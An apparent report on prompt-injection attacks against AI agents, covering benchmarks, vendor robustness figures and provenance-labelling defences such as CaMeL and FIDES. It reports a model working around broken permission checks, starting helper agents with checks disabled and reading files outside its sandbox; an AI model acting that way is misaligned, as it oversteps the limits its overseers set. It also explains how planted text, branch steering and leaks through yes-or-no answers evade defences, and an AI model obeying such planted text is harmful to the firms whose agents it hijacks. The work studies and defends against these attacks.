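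Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two such checks. "Probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Chu argues for combining defences across an agent's layers in this way, because a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another.

Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat both checks independently. If each check missed 10 per cent of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1 per cent would get past both. But text that looks like a normal part of the task might get past both checks, so the share could be as high as 10 per cent.

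### How AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject score an attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks set in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attack cases. In one banking task, similar to the clerk's, the agent is asked to pay a bill stored in a file, and the bill can contain the planted text.

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts, for example to see whether money went to the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if it achieves the attacker's specific goal, not if the model just becomes confused and stops. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that refused to do anything would otherwise look perfectly secure.

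The original results for GPT-4o are now out of date. Attacks succeeded in about 58 per cent of cases without a defence, 42 per cent with delimiters around tool results, and 8 per cent with a filter. The filter also raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. The attack text was the same for every defence, so even in 2024 the lower figures were weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knew which one to expect.

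*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) was a public contest in which people attacked a simulated e-mail assistant. Contestants could write only an e-mail, which the assistant might read while answering a user's ordinary request. To succeed, the e-mail had to reach the assistant, get past the defence, including any filter, undetected, and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address.

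The organisers used spotlighting, a commercial filter, a second language model as a judge, and a detector based on the model's internal activity, separately and together. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attack texts, or about 248 each. They could try again after each failure, so the contest models a persistent attacker better than AgentDojo's fixed text does. The share of submissions that succeeded depends on how long people kept trying and which defences they chose to attack, so it is not an estimate of the risk from an ordinary e-mail.

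Neither test counts a false summary as a success, and neither follows a stored note into later sessions.

### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including trained models, spotlighting and several filters. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a contest for human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

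The original tests had mostly replayed known attacks. Such tests can show that a defence stops careless attackers, and a firm may face many of those, but not what happens once an attacker studies the defence. The adaptive attackers had far more attempts and computing power than most criminals would use against one target, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't predict losses either.

Anthropic cites the paper in the Fable 5.1 card and agrees that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security. In 2026 it has responded by publishing results against attackers that refine their text, alongside results on a fixed collection. It also argues that these attackers are unrealistically strong, because they practise on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and each failed attempt may expose them.

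### Claude's results on known attacks

The Fable 5.1 card dates from 1 September 2026. Anthropic released the model's successor on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

The card's fixed collection comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack contests. The collection has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked across several models. The attacker tries to do serious, irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying it or moving money. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the number of attempts allowed, with the probes off.

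| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result from another developer was 9.2 per cent at 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards, so extra protection probably does not explain Claude's lead.

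Small differences between such figures deserve little weight. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts as 2.0 per cent, from an earlier version of the same benchmark. By September the rate was 4.8 per cent, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and Anthropic had begun requiring its misuse classifiers to be on.

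### Claude's results against an attacker that learns

Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its text through repeated trials. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then allowed it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models reasoned step by step before answering.

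| Model | Earlier attacker, probes off | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, probes off | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

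Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one, so anyone choosing between them on the earlier figures would have picked the model that later did worse.

The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 that would otherwise have succeeded, but they protected only two more scenarios. They help a great deal against an attacker with a single chance, but made almost no difference against one with 200.

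A separate safeguard seems to have made Fable 5.1 easier to attack. When its classifiers flag a request as possible misuse for hacking, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64 per cent of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack came through the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may overstate the newer model's resistance, because the diverted requests may contain the most effective attacks.

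Results also vary with the kind of work. When an agent operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only 2 of 2,800 attempts, with or without probes. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No attack on that model succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8 per cent of first attempts succeeded against an agent using a screen. A firm therefore can't apply a figure from one kind of work to an agent that files invoices. The two cards also can't show that Claude became worse at resisting injection in code, because the attacks changed as well as the models.

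### Figures for OpenAI and Google models

OpenAI reports attacks by the user separately from attacks in material the model reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts on Sol and, on the other two models in the family, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna.

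Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar gap for OpenAI's next-generation model, which resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. For an agent that reads strangers' files, the relevant figure is the 2.87 per cent of indirect attacks that succeeded. This is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 per cent, but it shows an improvement only if OpenAI ran the same attacks on both models.

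The available evidence for Gemini 4 comes from a security vendor, PromptArmor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks, which is a good result but did not mean it was immune.

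These numbers don't support a ranking of the three developers. OpenAI's rate per attempt, measured in its own environments, isn't comparable to Gray Swan's rate after 15 attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026 and found differences on every point it listed.

### Why a low rate per attempt can still matter

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

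Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's failure rate on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38 per cent after ten, close to the reported figure, but more than 99 per cent after 100.

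The likely reason is that some targets are easier to attack than others. The easy ones are compromised early, so later attempts are mostly against targets that have already resisted. In the earlier Shade test on Fable 5.1, 9 of 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, even though 9.26 per cent of attempts succeeded overall. If every attempt had had a 9.26 per cent chance of success, the odds against even one scenario withstanding all 200 would have been millions to one.

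In the extreme case, a 1 per cent average could mean that attacks always succeed against one target in a hundred and never against the rest. The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts against a randomly chosen firm would then be 1 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent expected if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance. A firm cannot easily tell which kind of target it is.

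Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who can learn from each failure and change the text. The 1 per cent rate may reflect a weak attacker. Opus 5's rate per attempt rose from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent when Gray Swan improved Shade. Many firms use the same agent, so text that works on one is likely to work on others. Anthropic gives the example of an e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes, where one successful text could compromise every agent that summarises it.

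### Restricting what the agent can do

A program with "least privilege" has only the permissions its job requires. The clerk's agent might be able to read one mailbox, save files in the suppliers' folder and write notes, but not send mail. An instruction to forward the firm's invoices would then fail even if it fooled the model. In its March 2026 guidance, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI agrees with David C that developers should limit the damage a successful attack can do. It adds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

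AgentDojo tested one defence in which the model chose the tools for the user's task before reading anything from outside, and the program removed all the others. Attacks on GPT-4o then succeeded in about 7 per cent of cases, and the agent completed roughly as many tasks as before.

However, in 17 per cent of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough to carry out the attack. For example, an agent that can pay a supplier can also send the money to the wrong account. Choosing tools in advance also fails when the agent must read something to learn what the task is, as when the clerk asks it to deal with whatever a supplier has requested.

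Limits on how a tool may be used can close part of that gap. The payment program could accept only accounts on an approved list, and the mail program could send only to existing contacts. The agent then can't pay a new supplier or answer a new customer, and someone has to keep the lists up to date. If staff let the agent add entries to save time, an attacker only has to get the agent to add the attacker's account or address first.

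The program that runs the tools has to enforce these limits, because a model may not follow a written rule. In nearly a third of LogJack's trials, one model executed fixes when told not to. Enforced limits can also fail. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and found cases in which it worked around broken permission checks or started helper agents with the checks disabled. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. In the monitored cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, but a planted instruction could exploit the same weaknesses.

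### Asking the user to approve

Confirmation preserves more of the agent's usefulness, since the agent can prepare any action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. It works poorly when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Suppose the invoice agent asks the clerk to approve 50 actions a day, and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker. The clerk would see a malicious request about once every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. By then, the clerk would probably no longer be reading the requests carefully.

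A clerk who carefully reads a request to pay a named supplier may still miss a wrong account number unless they compare it with a record that the agent did not write. Approval is most useful for a few important actions, such as a first payment to a new account, which the clerk can check with the supplier by phone. Asking the clerk to approve every saved file wastes the attention needed for those actions.

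Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this more automated arrangement, the probes and the classifier for tool calls decide what to block. Anthropic also tested auto mode on agents that use a web browser, with 110 scenarios and ten attack attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, across 10 scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode on.

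Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successful attacks would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 2.7 per cent of real scenarios are vulnerable. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were reused unchanged from tests against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than adapted to auto mode. Nasr and colleagues found this kind of test misleading.

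A classifier that blocks dangerous actions is unlikely to stop an invoice agent from saving a supplier's new account number, because saving such details is the agent's job. A rule that lets the agent write notes would also allow this, and a clerk asked to approve the note would see only a plausible number.

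## Tracking content provenance within one task

An account number looks the same whether it came from the firm's list of approved suppliers or from a stranger's PDF. The program that fetches the number can record its source as part of the number's provenance. Information-flow control uses provenance to decide which actions content may trigger and where it may be sent. Dorothy Denning published the underlying model for ordinary software in 1976, and several research groups have recently adapted it to agents.

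### Labels, sources and sinks

A source is a point where untrusted content enters the agent, such as the mailbox. A sink is an action with consequences, such as a payment or an outgoing message. The surrounding program attaches a label to content at the source and checks the label at the sink. It keeps the label outside the text, so a supplier cannot change the label by claiming in the invoice that the text comes from the clerk.

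Between source and sink, the model rewrites and combines its inputs, and nobody can reliably trace which of them shaped a particular sentence. The program therefore assumes that all of them did. Suppose a model or tool produces z from the inputs x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, and I is 1 for trusted content and 0 for untrusted content. The rule is then:

I(z) = min(I(x<sub>1</sub>), …, I(x<sub>n</sub>))

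An output is no more trusted than its least trusted input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) expresses this rule as trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, where ⊔ is the "join" symbol. This notation also covers labels with more than two levels.

A label records where content came from, not whether it is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the content that influenced an agent's decision from the content that justifies it. The genuine and forged bank notices described earlier both arrive from outside, so both get the untrusted label. Information-flow control can't tell them apart, but it can stop the agent from acting on either until someone has checked it.

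### Integrity and confidentiality

The labels described so far are integrity labels, which determine what actions a piece of content may cause. A confidentiality label determines who may receive the content. One common form is a list of permitted readers, R, and anything made from several inputs may go only to people who could read all of them:

R(z) = R(x<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ R(x<sub>n</sub>)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

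A firm usually needs both the confidentiality check and the integrity check. An attacker could still control the agent through a planted instruction if the firm used only the confidentiality check, as long as no data reached anyone who wasn't entitled to it. The integrity check alone would allow the agent to send out confidential data whenever trusted content led to that decision, on the assumption that the user intended it.

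### The invoice, value by value

Suppose the clerk's agent also has access to the firm's approved supplier list and a quotation from a rival furniture company. The table shows how the two rules apply to what the agent might produce.

| Content | Made from | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | – | Trusted | Anyone |
| Invoice PDF | – | Untrusted | Accounts, supplier |
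| Approved supplier list | – | Trusted | Accounts |
| Rival's quotation | – | Untrusted | Accounts, rival |
| Summary of the invoice | Request, PDF | min(1, 0) = 0, untrusted | Accounts, supplier |
| Account number in the PDF | Request, PDF | min(1, 0) = 0, untrusted | Accounts, supplier |
| Account number on the list | Request, list | min(1, 1) = 1, trusted | Accounts |
| Comparison of the two offers | Request, PDF, quotation | min(1, 0, 0) = 0, untrusted | Accounts |

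The agent may show the summary to the clerk, who is a permitted reader. It may also file the summary and the PDF if the clerk's request determines the folder, because a sensible filing policy requires a trusted folder name but accepts any contents. Payees and recipients may not come from untrusted text, so the agent can't pay the account listed in the PDF or e-mail the summary to an address it found there. It also can't send the comparison to either supplier, even if the clerk's request names the recipient, unless the policy lets the clerk override the list of readers.

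Taking the account number from the approved list prevents an invoice from redirecting the payment, but the amount still comes from the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that forbids a payment if untrusted content influenced either the recipient or the amount. Under that policy, the agent could pay an invoice unattended only if it took the amount from a trusted record, such as the firm's own purchase order. A policy that checked only the payee would let a forged invoice make the firm overpay, though only to a genuine supplier.

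This assumes that the decision to file or pay is trusted. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the PDF and then chooses the next tool call, so under the rule every later call is untrusted and the agent can't even file the invoice. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between a privileged model, which can use tools, and a quarantined one, which reads untrusted text and can't. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from 2025, adds labels to this design. With the clerk's invoice, it would work as follows:

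1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the attachment, extract the supplier, amount and due date, save the file and display a summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires reading the PDF, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns the requested values.
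4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the tags over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction in the PDF to forward the clerk's mail would reach only the quarantined model, which has no mail tool. The list of steps was complete before anyone opened the file, so the instruction can't add a step, but it can change the values that the quarantined model returns. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan looks up Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and sends him a message. Planted text in the channel could substitute another address without changing the plan. The tags are meant to let a policy catch this case and refuse to send a message to an address that came from the channel.

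Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem in two and a half years and considered CaMeL an exception. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who were testing a rival design in *AgentSys*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, compared with 30.7 per cent against an undefended agent, but CaMeL completed only 30.0 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with the undefended agent's 63.5 per cent. The loss would probably be smaller with a stronger model, because a small one may be poor at writing complete programs in advance, as CaMeL requires. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

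Nikolaou and colleagues later extended CaMeL to check the whole plan before it starts. Their software converts the plan's program into a diagram of every path it could take, then tests the paths against rules such as "no payment without prior approval". CaMeL itself checks its policies one call at a time, so it would detect a missing approval only when the plan reached the payment. If a path breaks a rule, the software sends a description of that path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to address injections that pass from one agent to another.

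*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must write branches in advance for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The best configuration kept 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks.

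They also found an attack that stays within the plan, which they call "branch steering". A web advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and because the plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Labels were little help here because the meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas a policy can forbid sending money to an untrusted recipient. A plan for invoices could have the same weakness if it contained a branch for urgent bills and the quarantined model decided which bills were urgent.

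### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that choose one step at a time. After each tool call, the surrounding program compares the label of every returned field with the label of the planning model's context. If a field is less trusted, the program stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do three things with it:

- pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents;
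- have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable;
- open it, which makes the context untrusted from then on.

The planner can have three e-mails summarised and the summary sent to a named colleague without opening the e-mails or the summary. The recipient is trusted because it comes from the user's request. The message is an untrusted variable, which the sending tool's policy can allow.

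Other tasks require the planner to learn something from the text, such as whether an e-mail asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer despite its untrusted source, because it carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence. But these bits can add up, and 27 yes-or-no answers would be enough to convey an eight-digit account number, which has 10<sup>8</sup> possible values. A policy that accepts single answers therefore needs a limit on how many the agent may combine. Costa and colleagues didn't test restricted answers because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

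In those tests, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. The AgentDojo defence described earlier, which chooses the tools before reading anything, reduced the number to 20. FIDES allowed 21 attacks with its policy checks switched off, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside, and none with the checks on.

The result of zero successful attacks means that no attack broke the policy, but planted text may still have influenced the agent in ways the policy allowed. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full system, which Costa and colleagues removed after inspecting them by hand. They attribute such discrepancies to scoring errors, actions that the policy permits, or altered text that doesn't change what the agent does.

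A field was labelled untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so whoever set the labels in effect knew where the attacker would write. A firm doesn't know this and has to decide for itself whether, for example, the sender's name in a mail log is safe.

The next table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed with no attack under way.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
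|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row shows how far labels spread when the planner reads everything itself. In Slack, four-fifths of the tasks became impossible. FIDES recovers some of that loss, but it completes about 50 per cent of tasks, weighting the four areas equally, compared with 84 per cent for the unprotected agent.

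In banking, GPT-4o's completion rate fell by 34 points when it had to work with variables, whose names it sometimes confused, and by another 12.5 points when the policy checks were on. The first drop should shrink as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES with the checks off was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent on average.

### What the checks guarantee

CaMeL and FIDES offer a guarantee that trained resistance and filters can't. If the labels are correct, the policies cover every consequential tool, and the agent can act only through the checks, then untrusted text can't cause a forbidden action, however the attacker words it and even if the attacker knows the defence. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so several kinds of harm remain possible.

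The summary may still be false. Costa and colleagues give the example of an e-mail containing an instruction to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model might follow it, and the agent would then send the empty summary to the right person. The policy could also require trusted contents, but then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail. The untrusted label helps the clerk only if the screen displays it and the clerk takes it as a reason to open the invoice.

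Information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. If the agent sends a harmless message only when a secret figure exceeds some limit, anyone who sees whether it arrives learns something about the figure. FIDES tracks the data passed to each tool, but not what an observer could infer from the choice or order of tools. Costa and colleagues decided against a stricter rule because it would have blocked nearly all outgoing actions after the agent had read anything confidential.

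Both designs treat the user's request as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among the gaps in CaMeL's security, along with manipulated output and leaks through side channels such as timing. If the clerk pasted a paragraph of the supplier's e-mail into the request, the planner would treat the supplier's words as the clerk's. The skill file in the Copilot Cowork attack poses a similar problem because the user wants the agent to follow it.

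Labels also don't correct bad judgement. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner, which couldn't see the untrusted transaction descriptions, treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy and the benchmark counted it as a success, but the agent had acted without reading the part of the record most likely to explain the payment.

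### Tasks that follow a document's instructions

Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The checks worked as intended in these cases, because a rule based on sources cannot distinguish a bill that specifies a payment from a planted instruction that demands one. The right steps depend on what the agent reads in 43.8 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, 42.9 per cent of its Slack tasks and 5 per cent of its office tasks. A firm can therefore roughly estimate how many tasks such checks could prevent its agent from completing by counting how many of its own tasks depend on what the agent reads.

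When a policy blocks an action, the agent can ask a person for approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison is therefore unfair, because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected agent that needs supervision. They measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without approval, assuming that an ordinary agent must ask before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3 per cent of tasks and the label-based FIDES agent completed 50.1 per cent, so by this measure labels let the agent do more on its own.

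Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1 per cent. It uses the same checks as FIDES, but its planner also receives the policies and can take them into account. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label to trusted. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, the user endorses it once instead of approving ten actions.

Endorsement reduces the number of requests but makes each one more consequential. The clerk may endorse an invoice because nothing looks wrong with it. If the endorsement covers the extracted text, it also covers any white text the clerk couldn't see, and the planner will treat that text as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and stop a harmful action, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work. For PDFs and Office files, the screen would at least have to display the text the model will receive.

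### Who sets the labels and policies

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label them. An unlabelled mail tool would therefore let in every invoice as trusted content, without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more actions in agents that are not fully labelled.

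Microsoft also built experimental support for labels into GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and, with GitHub, into the server that connects agents to GitHub's code repositories. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This rule is easy to automate, but it depends on where a file is stored rather than who wrote it, so a file that an employee received from outside would be labelled as trusted if it were in a private repository.

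A developer who wants to connect other services through Microsoft's experimental gateway must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and write or choose a policy. For the clerk's agent, someone must decide whether the payment tool should check the amount as well as the payee, and who may read each supplier's folder. A mistake in one of these decisions is as serious as a software flaw, and a benchmark that comes with sensible policies won't reveal it.

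### Isolation without labels

Wen and colleagues keep most untrusted text out of the main agent's context without tracking labels. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields it expects back, such as a name and an e-mail address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in the fields, after which the worker and the text are discarded. The main agent accepts the result only if it is valid structured data.

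Their tests suggest why removing the text helps. In four-step AgentDojo tasks, planted text succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when an undefended agent first read it in the first step, 15.4 per cent in the second and 5.9 per cent in the third. Text that arrives early can influence every later decision. However, the early attacks may also happen to be easier, so persistence may not explain the whole difference.

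On GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.7 to 2.2 per cent. In the full system, a second model reviews the workers' risky tool calls and a third removes suspicious instructions. This reduced the share to 0.8 per cent. The full system completed 64.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended agent and more than twice as many as CaMeL in the same test.

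AgentSys gets this result by giving up the guarantee. A field can contain any text, so a planted instruction may pass through in a name field. A false account number would pass through an account number field even more easily because it is the kind of content the field is meant to hold, and no label would show that it came from the PDF. This may be a good trade-off for an agent that reads newsletters, but an agent that can make payments would still need a check on where the payee came from.

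### Enforcement in the operating system

All these designs require a developer to build or rebuild the agent around them. Argus, the system Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) present in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, needs no changes to the agent or the model. It checks the agent's requests to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which a program has to go through to open a file, start another program or use the network.

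Argus records what the user typed, and a model uses it to list permissions: the files and addresses named in the request and what the user wants done with them. Argus discards any permission that the user's exact words don't support. It doesn't take permissions from the rest of the conversation, because the agent's own messages may repeat an address from a planted instruction. When the agent tries to send data out or change files outside its working folder, Argus holds the operation until it finds a permission that covers it.

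Argus also tracks sensitive data as it passes between programs. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to fix a failing software test, and a file contains an instruction to upload the user's cloud password. One program reads the password and passes it to a second, which tries to connect to an outside address. Argus marks both programs as carrying sensitive data, holds the connection and stops only the second program, so the agent can continue the repair.

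Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1, with 126 attack runs and 43 harmless ones. Argus stopped 61.1 to 100 per cent of attacks, depending on the model, averaging 74.1 per cent, and retained at least 96.8 per cent of the agents' usefulness. CaMeL and FIDES had much better reported results, with no successful attacks, but Argus was tested against different attacks, which ran real commands. One likely reason for the gap is that a user's request rarely names everything a task needs. When no permission matches an operation, Argus uses another language model to judge whether it fits the request, and that model can be wrong.

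The kernel also has limited information about what an action means. It can block a connection to an unknown server, but an e-mail to the wrong person may go through the same approved mail server as one to the right person. Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false content into a file the user asked the agent to edit. If the clerk asks for a summary of the invoice in a particular file, Argus can block unauthorised changes to files outside the agent's working folder, but it can't check whether the amount in the summary is correct.

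## Tracking content provenance through storage and between files

CaMeL and FIDES keep their labels in the program that runs the agent. When the clerk's agent saves a note about an invoice, that program usually stores only the words. The next session loads the note as ordinary text and has no label to check before a payment. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that FIDES enforces labels while the agent plans but does not carry them into the summary the agent saves.

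### Where labels get lost

A summary may combine the clerk's request, the invoice and the supplier list in one sentence. A program that labels only whole documents cannot then match each claim to its source. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, reports that provenance is usually the first thing lost when memories are consolidated.

Exporting text or pasting it into another document also separates it from any label in the agent's database. This helped the Word worm, because a colleague who received an infected report saw it only as the employee's work.

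A program could label everything it derives from a stranger's text as untrusted. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that this is safer but could prevent much of an agent's useful work. How much it prevents depends on how much text shares a label. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, each memory entry has its own label. With a single label for the whole session, one e-mail from a stranger and one secret file would make every entry both untrusted and secret.

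A later session needs four facts about a note:

- its source, such as an e-mailed PDF;
- the trust level the program gave that source;
- the changes since then, because a note that a model has rewritten three times still comes from the PDF;
- any confirmation by the user, so that the agent doesn't have to guess from the wording whether someone approved the account.

### The memory firewall

Xu and colleagues, who named the laundering problem, built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (July 2026) to keep these facts. It stores each memory as a record with six parts:

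m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

Here c is the content, s the source, τ the trust level, h the history of changes, r the risk labels, and e a flag for material from outside. A language model writes c, and ordinary software fills in the rest from the platform's event log. If an invoice contains the words "the clerk has confirmed this account", they could end up in c, but they can't change τ.

The trust levels run from lowest to highest:

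| Level | Example from the accounts department |
|---|---|
| Unknown | A note with no recorded source |
| External | The invoice PDF |
| Trusted tool | The firm's approved supplier list |
| User history | Something the clerk said in an earlier session |
| User confirmed | An account the clerk has approved for payment |
| System | The platform's own settings |

The firewall then applies the lowest-label rule from the previous section to each claim in a note. If q is a claim in memory m, and supp(q) is the set of original observations o<sub>i</sub> that support it, then:

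auth(q, m) ≤ min{auth(o<sub>i</sub>) : o<sub>i</sub> ∈ supp(q)}

Only an event the platform has recorded, such as a confirmation by the user, can raise a claim's authority above this limit. That event must match the user, the target of the action, the kind of risk and any limits on scope. Reading a file through a trusted tool doesn't raise the file's authority, so an invoice fetched by the firm's own mail program remains external.

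Before the agent acts, a gate compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action.

| Action | Examples | Lowest level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching, opening a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Outside effect | Sending mail, deleting a file | User confirmed |
| Purchase | Paying, booking | User confirmed |
| Credentials | Changing a password | User confirmed |

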